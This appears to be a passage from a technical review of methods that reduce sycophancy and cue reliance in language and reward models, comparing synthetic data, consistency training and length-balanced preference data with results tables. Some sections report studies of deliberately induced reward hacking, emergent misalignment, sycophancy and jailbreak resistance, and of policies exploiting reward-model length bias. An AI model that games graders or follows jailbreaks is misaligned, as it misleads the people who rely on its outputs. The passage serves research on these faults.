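The best mix of synthetic and instruction data depended on the test. For the sums, 16% synthetic data was enough, as long as some instruction data remained. On the opinion questions, a higher share of synthetic data almost always reduced agreement further, with the largest reductions above 66%. The five-to-one ratio, or 83% synthetic data, was a compromise between the two.

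Most of the improvement on sums came within the first 500 training steps. On opinion questions, agreement with the user fell during the first 1,000 steps, then slowly began to rise as training continued to 2,000. Longer training could therefore undo part of the improvement on opinion questions.

The gains also depended on the wording of the prompt. They were largest on the sums and the questions about language processing, whose prompts resemble the training template, and smaller on philosophy and politics, whose prompts look different. Wei and colleagues take the smaller gains as evidence that the method isn't entirely limited to its template. That seems fair, but they tested only one dialogue format and two families of questions.

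The test on sums has a more serious gap, because the right answer is always "Disagree". A model that judged each sum correctly would score 100%, but so would one that rejected every sum. Including correct sums would have distinguished the two. The team tried this in preliminary experiments, but the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise a correct sum even when no user opinion was given. The team therefore left open whether the trained models would still agree with a user who was right.

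### A rerun on a newer small model

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared their own method with the recipe. They ran the recipe on SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Instead of claims about labelled texts, they used 1,000 true/false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths. They drafted the questions with ChatGPT and then checked them. Each question has a matching statement in which a user gives an opinion.

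They trained the model on 800 questions, each with and without the statement, always using the correct answer as the target. Other methods instead use the model's own answer to the question without the statement, so they need no labels. They then tested the model on 100 other questions and counted how often adding the statement changed its answer.

Their own method needs no correct answers. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The model answers the same question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer then earns

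$$\log\frac{\text{share of the 64 responses that give this answer}}{\text{average predicted share for this answer}}$$

plus a term for how accurate its prediction was. (The average is a geometric mean.) If 40 of the 64 responses say "true" and the average prediction was 50%, each "true" earns log(0.625/0.5), or about 0.22. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with large enough groups, an honest answer earns more on average than one that copies the user. They don't prove that training on this reward reduces sycophancy, and they note that it would preserve an error the model sincerely makes.

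They compared both methods with three others. The first is reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct answer. The second, pinpoint tuning, trains only the attention heads that seem most responsible for sycophancy, 32 in this case. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, SMART, which searches for chains of reasoning, rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, and trains the model on the result.

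The table shows the results under a plain prompt, which asks only for an answer, and a prediction prompt, which also asks for the percentage. "Changed" is the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion, and "accuracy" is the resulting gain or loss in accuracy. Before training, the model changed about 23% of its answers under the plain prompt.

| Method | Changed, plain prompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Changed, prediction prompt | Accuracy, prediction prompt | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
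|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 points | 2% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 7% | +20 points | 9.37 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 points | 2% | +22 points | 6.85 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 points | 19% | −12 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 points | 16% | +14 points | 1.10 (second stage only) |

The synthetic data did at least as well as every alternative under both prompts, with about one eightieth of the compute that the Bayesian Truth Serum used. But the differences between the best methods are small. The gap between 1% and 4% is only three of the 100 test questions, and the team trained each model only once. The test also favoured the synthetic data more than the original tests did, because the training and test questions came from the same set, whereas Wei and colleagues had trained on claims about texts and tested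 on sums.

Mytsyk and colleagues also adapted SYCON-Bench into a set of conversations in which a user pushes back over five turns. They didn't test the synthetic-data recipe on these conversations, so the rerun doesn't show whether the recipe helps under repeated pressure. Their own method raised the average number of turns before the model gave way by 0.18 to 1.04 in all five small models they tried, and the gain was statistically significant in three. On the true/false questions, it clearly reduced sycophancy in only two of the five.

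Counting changed answers can be misleading. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score. This happened in two of the team's training runs, and only the models' accuracy revealed it. The count also treats every change as a fault, even when a user's correct opinion leads the model from a wrong answer to the right one.

### Whether a user's opinion is evidence

That second problem applies to the training data too, because a model that ignores what users think also ignores what they know. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, and that many tests of sycophancy can't distinguish flattery from a reasonable change of mind.

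Their standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after a user has agreed with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{user agrees})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{user agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{user agrees} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{user agrees} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose users are right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The last fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the user says the claim is true, a model that gave it a 40% chance of being true should raise this to 73% and change its answer. A model that gave it a 1% chance should raise this only to about 4% and keep its answer. A model should defer to such a user when it gives its own answer less than an 80% chance of being right.

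In Wei and colleagues' synthetic data, users are right half the time, so their opinions should not affect the answer, and the target answers are correct for that data. The objection is that real users are right more than half the time on at least some subjects. The imaginary users are also all linguists, and the prompts present each claim as one about linguistics, so the examples treat even an expert's opinion on their own field as no evidence of the right answer.

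The filter makes this less of a problem in training because it keeps only claims that the model can already answer correctly without help, where a user's opinion usually adds little. But the model may also start ignoring the user's opinion on questions where it is unsure or wrong, and the filter removes the examples from which it could have learned to behave differently there.

Recent models seem to handle users' claims much like other information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. The models also followed it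 more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose. Telling a model that its answer would be seen only by an independent grader, not by the user, made little difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that models agree only to win the user's approval, but the models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to measure sycophancy. They ask the model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the user's. They count the extra shift in the last case as sycophantic, because the user's opinion has no more support than the third party's.

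If sycophancy and useful updating are closely connected, reducing one may reduce the other. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, with claims supporting the correct answer. Across the original and added questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%.

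Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar effect within a single model. The more they reduced agreement with users, the more they also reduced agreement with reliable sources. The correlation was 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 for two open models, where the team also altered internal activations. These results make the trade-off a real possibility, but they don't show that the recipe causes it, because none of these methods involves fine-tuning on synthetic data.

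### Testing for overcorrection

Beigi and colleagues directly tested fine-tuning on synthetic data for this fault. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly. They then added a user hint, "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure", and counted how often the model accepted it.

The table shows these figures alongside the models' accuracy when the user's question contained a false belief. A good method should score well on both. "Step by step" is a prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers, and "outcome reward" is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. All three models have about 7 billion parameters.

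| Method | Llama 2: accuracy despite false belief | Llama 2: correct hints accepted | Mistral: accuracy despite false belief | Mistral: correct hints accepted | Qwen2.5: accuracy despite false belief | Qwen2.5: correct hints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 6.8% | Not reported | 8.1% | Not reported | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Step by step | 4.2% | 75.2% | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
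| Synthetic data | 20.1% | 35.2% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Outcome reward | 28.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 48.4% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The models trained on synthetic data accepted the fewest correct hints, and their resistance to false beliefs improved only moderately. The outcome reward did better on both measures in all three models, and SMART did better still. SMART's accuracy on Llama 2 is uncertain, because the 31.6-point gain that Beigi and colleagues report would make it 38.4% instead of 48.4%. Even the lower figure would leave SMART ahead of the other methods.

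We can't tell from these numbers how much of the models' resistance to hints came from the training, because there is no acceptance rate for the untreated models. The nearest substitute is the 61% to 75% acceptance rate with the step-by-step prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. But reasoning step by step may itself make a model more likely to accept a hint, in which case the gap between the two rows overstates the effect of the synthetic data.

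It's also unclear how closely the synthetic data in this comparison followed the original recipe. Beigi and colleagues describe it as data meant to promote disagreement with incorrect prompts. In the original, half the users are right, and the model learns to agree with their claims when those are true. If the users in the tested version were mostly wrong, the data would work like a set of flipped pairs, and overcorrection would be expected. If it kept the original balance, the result is more worrying, because a model could then overcorrect even when its training data rewards contradicting the user no more often than agreeing.

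Mytsyk and colleagues found the reverse ranking. Under the plain prompt, 1% of answers still changed with synthetic data, compared with 17% with SMART. The two teams used different models and questions, and each had to reconstruct the other methods. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained and tested on the same kind of questions, which probably helped the synthetic data. Neither comparison is enough to conclude that one method is better in general.

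Every hint in the hint test is correct, so a model that accepted anything would score 100%. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of mind by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be right. By that standard, a model that is fairly sure of its answer may have good reason to reject a hint from a user who says they are unsure, even when the hint is correct. A fairer test would offer correct and incorrect hints in the same words and measure how much more often the model accepts the correct ones.

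### Training a model to use evidence

Including examples in which the model should change its mind can reduce the risk of stubbornness. Atwell and colleagues do this for questions whose answers are uncertain, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a new piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be if it did not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence.

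They use this probability as a training target, either in supervised fine-tuning or in a version of DPO that prefers whichever response comes closer to it. They report that both methods significantly reduced sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule. Because the target doesn't depend on the user's opinion, the model still learns to give no weight to an opinion given without evidence, but it also learns to respond to evidence. The approach can't correct the model's starting estimates, so if those are wrong, the model can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still reach a wrong answer.

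A developer who wanted the model to give some weight to users' opinions could change the coin toss in the original recipe so that, for example, users who cite a reliable source are right 90% of the time and users who merely assert something are right 50% of the time. The examples would also have to include claims the model is unsure about, since a reliable user can help with those. Because the opinion would predict the right answer only in some examples, the model would have to learn when to rely on it, which is harder than learning to ignore it.

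## Training a model to answer the same with and without the cue

Wei and colleagues' method needs a correct answer for every training claim, whereas consistency training uses the model's own answers. A developer asks the model a question without the cue, then adds the cue and trains the model to give the same answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this method to train GPT-3.5 to ignore users' suggested answers. The training also weakened most of the eight other cues they tested, though it had almost no effect on position bias. At best, consistency training makes the model answer as it would without the cue, and later work suggests that it can make an already sycophantic model worse.

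### One question, step by step

Chua and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce nutrients and chose A. With a cue pointing to B, it argued that oil can break down and, on balance, add nutrients, and chose B. The training example pairs the prompt containing the cue with the model's original reasoning for A. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then makes that response more probable.

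The developer picks the suggested option at random, so it sometimes matches the model's own answer. The random choice keeps the suggestion from predicting the target, as the coin toss does in Wei and colleagues' data.

Let $x$ be the plain question, $x^+$ the question with the cue, and $\pi_0$ the model before training. If the developer samples the targets from $\pi_0$, the average loss for one question is

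$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x^+)\big] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x^+)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the original model, so training can reduce only the KL term. That term reaches zero when the trained model answers questions containing the cue exactly as the original model answered them without it. A model that got 80% of the plain questions right would therefore return to 80% accuracy on questions with the cue but not exceed it.

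### What the model's own answers can teach

The method needs no labels, so it works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. It can also use questions that the model gets wrong, which Wei and colleagues filter out. The targets are in the model's own style, so training on them doesn't teach it another model's habits or errors.

The drawback is that the model's wrong answers also become training targets. If the model wrongly chose A and the user correctly suggests B, the training example teaches the model to stay with A. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the datasets behind the training questions ranged from 58.6% to 91.1%, so many of the targets were wrong. Consistency training treats every suggestion as irrelevant and can make the model stubborn, as can synthetic data in which users are right only half the time.

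The targets also never mention the cue, since it wasn't in the prompt that produced them. A model could therefore learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still following it. Chua and colleagues checked by hand and found that GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the answers that followed it before training, and in none afterwards. Mentions were already so rare before training that the drop is little evidence either way on whether training teaches the model to hide the cue's influence.

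### From one cue to eight others

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, so their exact figures are now of historical interest. The training cue was a remark from the user about which option they thought was right. To vary it, the team had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases, added a negated version and moved the remark around in the prompt. They trained on 10,000 examples with this cue, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses. They also trained a control model in the same way on its own answers, but without any cue in the prompts.

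For most cues, the test used 600 questions from four datasets that were absent from training. It measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For the "Are you sure?" and position cues, it measured how often the model changed its answer. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Cue | How it appears in the test | Before training | Control | Consistency training | Reduction |
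|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | The user says which option they think is right | 23% | 16% | 3% | 86% |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% | 66% |
| Answer before reasoning | The conversation already contains a wrong answer from the model, which it must explain | 33% | 32% | 25% | 26% |
| Wrong example | The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 71% |
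| Wrong argument | The prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 11% |
| Black squares | Squares mark the right options in the examples, then a wrong one in the question | 52% | 34% | 21% | 59% |
| Hindsight | Good bets always pay off in the examples, but not in the question | 34% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| Irrelevant fact | The prompt contains a remark about the letters in a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 58% |
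| Position | The model compares two responses in both orders | 51% | 48% | 49% | 5% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | | 43% | 38% | 27% | 37% |

The control's rate also fell, from 43% to 38%, so about a third of the 37% average reduction came from further training on the model's own answers and had nothing to do with the cue. For the black squares, the control accounts for more than half of the reduction. Consistency training still beat the control on every held-out cue except position, and these differences were statistically significant.

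Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in how much the model's resistance to each cue improved. Sycophancy doesn't explain the differences, because resistance improved almost as much for the black squares as for "Are you sure?", which is another form of sycophancy. They suggest that a wrong argument is hard to resist because the model copies its flawed steps, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards an option. Position adds no text to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore. A developer also can't produce a clean target for it, because the options have to be listed in some order.

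Much of the transfer depended on varying the wording. With a single version of the user's remark, training reduced the effect of held-out cues by an average of 20%, not much more than the control's 12%. Including reasoning in the targets mattered less, since training on answers alone still reduced the effect of held-out cues on the model's reasoning by 30%.

The training did not make GPT-3.5 less sensitive to wording in general. Chua and colleagues asked it ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much its answers varied by entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. Training a model to ignore a remark that points to an option apparently doesn't teach it that two phrasings of a question are equivalent.

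Training raised accuracy on prompts with a misleading suggestion from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the trained model's 59.4% without one. Accuracy on plain questions fell by about two points, as it did for the control. The clearest side effect was on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Such tasks are rare, but the drop shows that the model had become somewhat worse at following users even when they wanted their own words repeated.

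The model also gave fewer persuasive wrong answers. Chua and colleagues graded the reasoning by hand without knowing which model had written it. The share of all responses that followed a cue while giving coherent, plausible reasoning fell from 27.2% to 15.1%, compared with 21.9% for the control. Human raters have difficulty catching such answers, so a method that doesn't rely on raters has an advantage here.

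### Matching answers or matching activations

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared Chua and colleagues' method with a version that acts inside the network. As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The activation version trains the model so that these vectors are the same with and without the cue:

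$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x^+) - h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, and the target $h_0$ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. The model writes no answers during this training, so there are no target answers that could be wrong.

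Before training this way, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching the vectors would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion and replaced its vectors with those from the same question without the suggestion. The share of answers that avoided the suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Replacing the vectors in only one layer raised it to 65%.

They then trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. For comparison, they used two other methods with the same prompts. One was supervised fine-tuning on old answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. The other was DPO, which used the model's answer to the plain question as the chosen response and its answer to the question with the cue as the rejected one.

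Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy without a suggestion. Both come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Untreated | Old answers | DPO | Consistent activations | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
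| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points, mostly without loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. Matching answers improved it by 3.2 points but lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, while matching activations improved it by 0.7 points and lowered its accuracy by 2.5.

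The old answers hurt Gemini most, lowering its accuracy by almost 24 points. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this is an extreme case, but it supports the argument for using a model's own answers. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

The suggested option was always wrong in this test, so a model that had learned to avoid any suggestion would score 100%. There is no sign of this in the results. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of questions wrong without a suggestion. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any given one about 13% of the time, so it would score about 87% if it ignored the user's suggestion. The trained versions score 62% to 72%, so they still follow the user fairly often. By the same calculation, every model in the table scores lower than it would if it ignored the suggestion.

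Matching a model's answers to prompts with and without the cue seems to change the model differently from matching its activations. In Gemma 3 4B, matching answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and matching activations hardly lowered the loss on answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes two more methods, which match other internal quantities. It finds that methods that match internal quantities make a similar correction in the middle layers, and that matching answers has a different effect.

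Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In one test, training Gemini to give the same answer with and without the jailbreak cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

They warn that if a model behaves badly on the plain prompts, the method can make it consistently unsafe. To prevent this, they kept only prompts on which the model originally behaved safely. Someone therefore still has to judge the model's answers, though nobody has to write better ones.

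### When the model's own answers are the problem

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied what happens when that condition fails. They fine-tuned open models to each have one of four faults, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again.

- For sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. The users were always right in training and always wrong in the test.
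- For reward hacking, they trained models to exploit flaws in how someone grades a task, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- For emergent misalignment, they trained models on narrow harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, which made them behave badly on other subjects too.
- For spurious correlations, they used restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with certain ratings, a link they reversed in the test.

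The table covers 20 runs for each combination, on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It shows how many runs reduced the fault and how much the fault's frequency changed on average.

| Fault | Consistent answers: runs improved | Average change | Consistent activations: runs improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% | −48.5 points | 100% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.5 points | 95% | −17.2 points |
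| Spurious correlation | 70% | −13.2 points | 30% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 35% | +10.0 points | 10% | +18.8 points |

The rise in sycophancy is statistically significant for matching activations but not for matching answers. The results for spurious correlations are not significant for either method.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary assistants, which rarely give sycophantic answers to plain questions. Africa and Mani's fine-tuned models were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain questions were often sycophantic too, and training spread the fault. This explanation seems likely in general, but the details are less clear. In their example, the plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no claim for the model to agree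 with.

They hypothesize more broadly that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Differences between two models are only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one model.

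They also tested two other methods. Training on whichever of several generated answers the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its first draft raised it by 7.8 points. Training on a single unselected answer left it almost unchanged. Selection and revision may explain these increases, but they can't explain the increases for the two methods in the table, which use neither.

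Compliance with harmful requests, which the training didn't target, also rose. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of such compliance, went from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. These runs combine several methods and faults, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of matching answers or activations.

Africa and Mani deliberately introduced faults into all of these models, and an ordinary assistant may respond differently. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions without instruction tuning but left it unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first and repeating safety tests after consistency training.

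### Equal scores for paraphrased responses

A reward model gives scores instead of answers, so the equivalent is to train it to score two versions of a response equally. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this with paraphrases. They had a language model reword each response $y$ in a dataset with human scores $s$, giving $\tilde y$, and minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

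The second term treats the two versions as a tie. It needs no human score, but a reward model trained on it alone could give every response the same score. The first term prevents this.

A simpler alternative is to add the paraphrases as extra data with the original's human score. If that score is 3 and the reward model gives the original 3 and the paraphrase 2, the loss is 1 with the extra data and 10 with the equal-score term. If the reward model gives both versions 2.5, the loss is 0.5 with the extra data and 0.25 with the equal-score term. The equal-score term therefore penalizes a gap between the two versions much more heavily.

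To test the result, Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better response. Their 28 alterations include typos, added quotation marks and misleading comments in code. The mathematics questions contain an accidental cue, since every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

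The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered ones.

| Type of question | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Equal-score term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

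The equal-score term roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs in both chat categories, but a large part of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On difficult chat, the drop shrank by about 8 points because accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original pairs and rose by 3.6 on the altered ones. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both. Wu and colleagues consider the altered pairs the better guide to quality, since high scores on the original ones may partly reflect accidental cues like the answer format. That is reasonable for mathematics, but it doesn't explain the lower accuracy on altered safety questions. They attribute that loss to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

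The reward model also became more robust to alterations it had not seen in training. On difficult chat, the drop from alterations other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing hardly changed on difficult chat (6.6 to 6.4 points) and rose slightly on reasoning questions. The training may therefore have helped less by teaching the model that paraphrases are equivalent than by making its scores less sensitive to small changes in the text generally.

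Wu and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt. They also fine-tuned a model on responses chosen this way. A judge model preferred the results from the equal-score version to those from the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned some of its preferences. The overall preference rate also doesn't show which cues the chosen responses rely on. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation can move from a corrected cue to another.

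## Length-controlled preference pairs for reward models

Reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. To prevent this, a developer can make the longer response win half the time in the training pairs, rewrite responses to differ in length but not in content, or state the desired length in the prompt. Balancing the wins is the simplest method, but it often makes the reward model less accurate and can leave it slightly biased towards short responses. In one experiment, rewritten pairs led to shorter and better-liked answers, although the reward models trained on these pairs did no better than chance on most standard tests.

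### How a reward model learns to score length

A mild length imbalance in the preference data is enough to teach a reward model to favor longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each conversation, one from a prompt asking for a helpful answer and one from a prompt asking for an unhelpful answer.

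The longer response won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. When the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the dataset with the smallest imbalance produced the strongest correlation.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model predicted each training pair. For most pairs, the scores of the two responses stayed close, so the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs it predicted confidently, the longer response won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response. Length is easier to detect than quality, so a small number of easy pairs may have had an outsized effect.

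Reinforcement learning then exploited the bias, and the average response on WebGPT grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the team compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also tried a reward that measured only how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model.

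### Three measures of length bias

The correlation between reward and length is the easiest measure to compute. A positive correlation doesn't prove a length bias, since longer responses may contain more useful information. Nor does a correlation of zero rule one out, because a single coefficient can miss a nonlinear relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found such a relationship. Reward rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among very long ones.

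A second measure is accuracy on pairs in which the shorter response is better. A reward model that always picks the longer response scores 0% on these pairs. Accuracy on pairs in which the longer response is better is also needed, because a model that always picks the shorter response would score 100% on the first group. Zhao and colleagues report both. The longer response is better in 58% of their test pairs, so a model that always picks it would score 0% on the first group, 100% on the second and 58% overall, and the overall score could be mistaken for modest skill.

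The length-controlled win rate measures the policy instead of the reward model. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares the policy's responses with reference responses. Judge models favour long responses too, so the benchmark uses a statistical model to estimate how often the policy would have won if both responses had been equally long.

### Making the longer response win half the time

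If the longer response wins in 650 of 1,000 preference pairs, a developer can drop 300 of those 650 pairs at random, which leaves 350 wins for each length, or add 300 pairs in which the shorter response wins, which makes it 650 each. Either way, length alone no longer predicts the label.

Length may still correlate with quality. Suppose the longer response is more accurate in 520 of the original pairs and the shorter one in 220, and raters always choose the more accurate response. In the other 260 pairs, the responses are equally accurate, and each length wins 130 times. These raters have no length bias, and longer responses win more often only because they are more often the more accurate of the two.

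| Training set | Pairs | Longer is more accurate | Shorter is more accurate | Equally accurate, longer wins | Equally accurate, shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 520 | 220 | 130 | 130 |
| 300 longer winners dropped at random | 700 | 280 | 220 | 70 | 130 |
| 300 pairs added, shorter is more accurate | 1,300 | 520 | 520 | 130 | 130 |
| 300 pairs added, equally accurate, shorter wins | 1,300 | 520 | 220 | 130 | 430 |

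Dropping pairs at random also removes pairs whose two responses are equally accurate. The shorter response now wins 65% of the equally accurate pairs that remain, so a reward model that can recognise accuracy will learn to prefer short responses, a preference the raters didn't have. This is the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, in which a cue gains weight through its correlation with a core feature. If the raters had favoured length in the equally accurate pairs, dropping pairs would have offset some of that bias, but a developer can't tell from the figure of 650 which case applies.

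Adding pairs works only if they are the right kind. Adding 300 pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate leaves length uncorrelated with both the label and accuracy. If the 300 added pairs are instead ones in which a concise answer is preferred to an equally accurate padded one, the shorter response wins 77% of the pairs whose responses are equally accurate, and the reward model learns a stronger preference for brevity than it does when pairs are dropped.

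Equal counts also don't control for how much longer the longer response is. If it has 200 extra tokens when it wins but 20 when it loses, the chosen responses in a balanced set are still 90 tokens longer on average. Singhal and colleagues therefore balanced their pairs in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus pairs.

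### How little balancing helped at first

Singhal and colleagues compared balancing with two other changes to the data. In one, they retrained the reward model on the roughly half of the pairs on which an earlier version had been least confident. In the other, called random pairing, they added pairs in which a prompt's rejected response is labeled as better than a chosen response from a different prompt. The rejected response is at least about the right question, so the reward model should learn to reward relevance.

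Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy and the correlation between its scores and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
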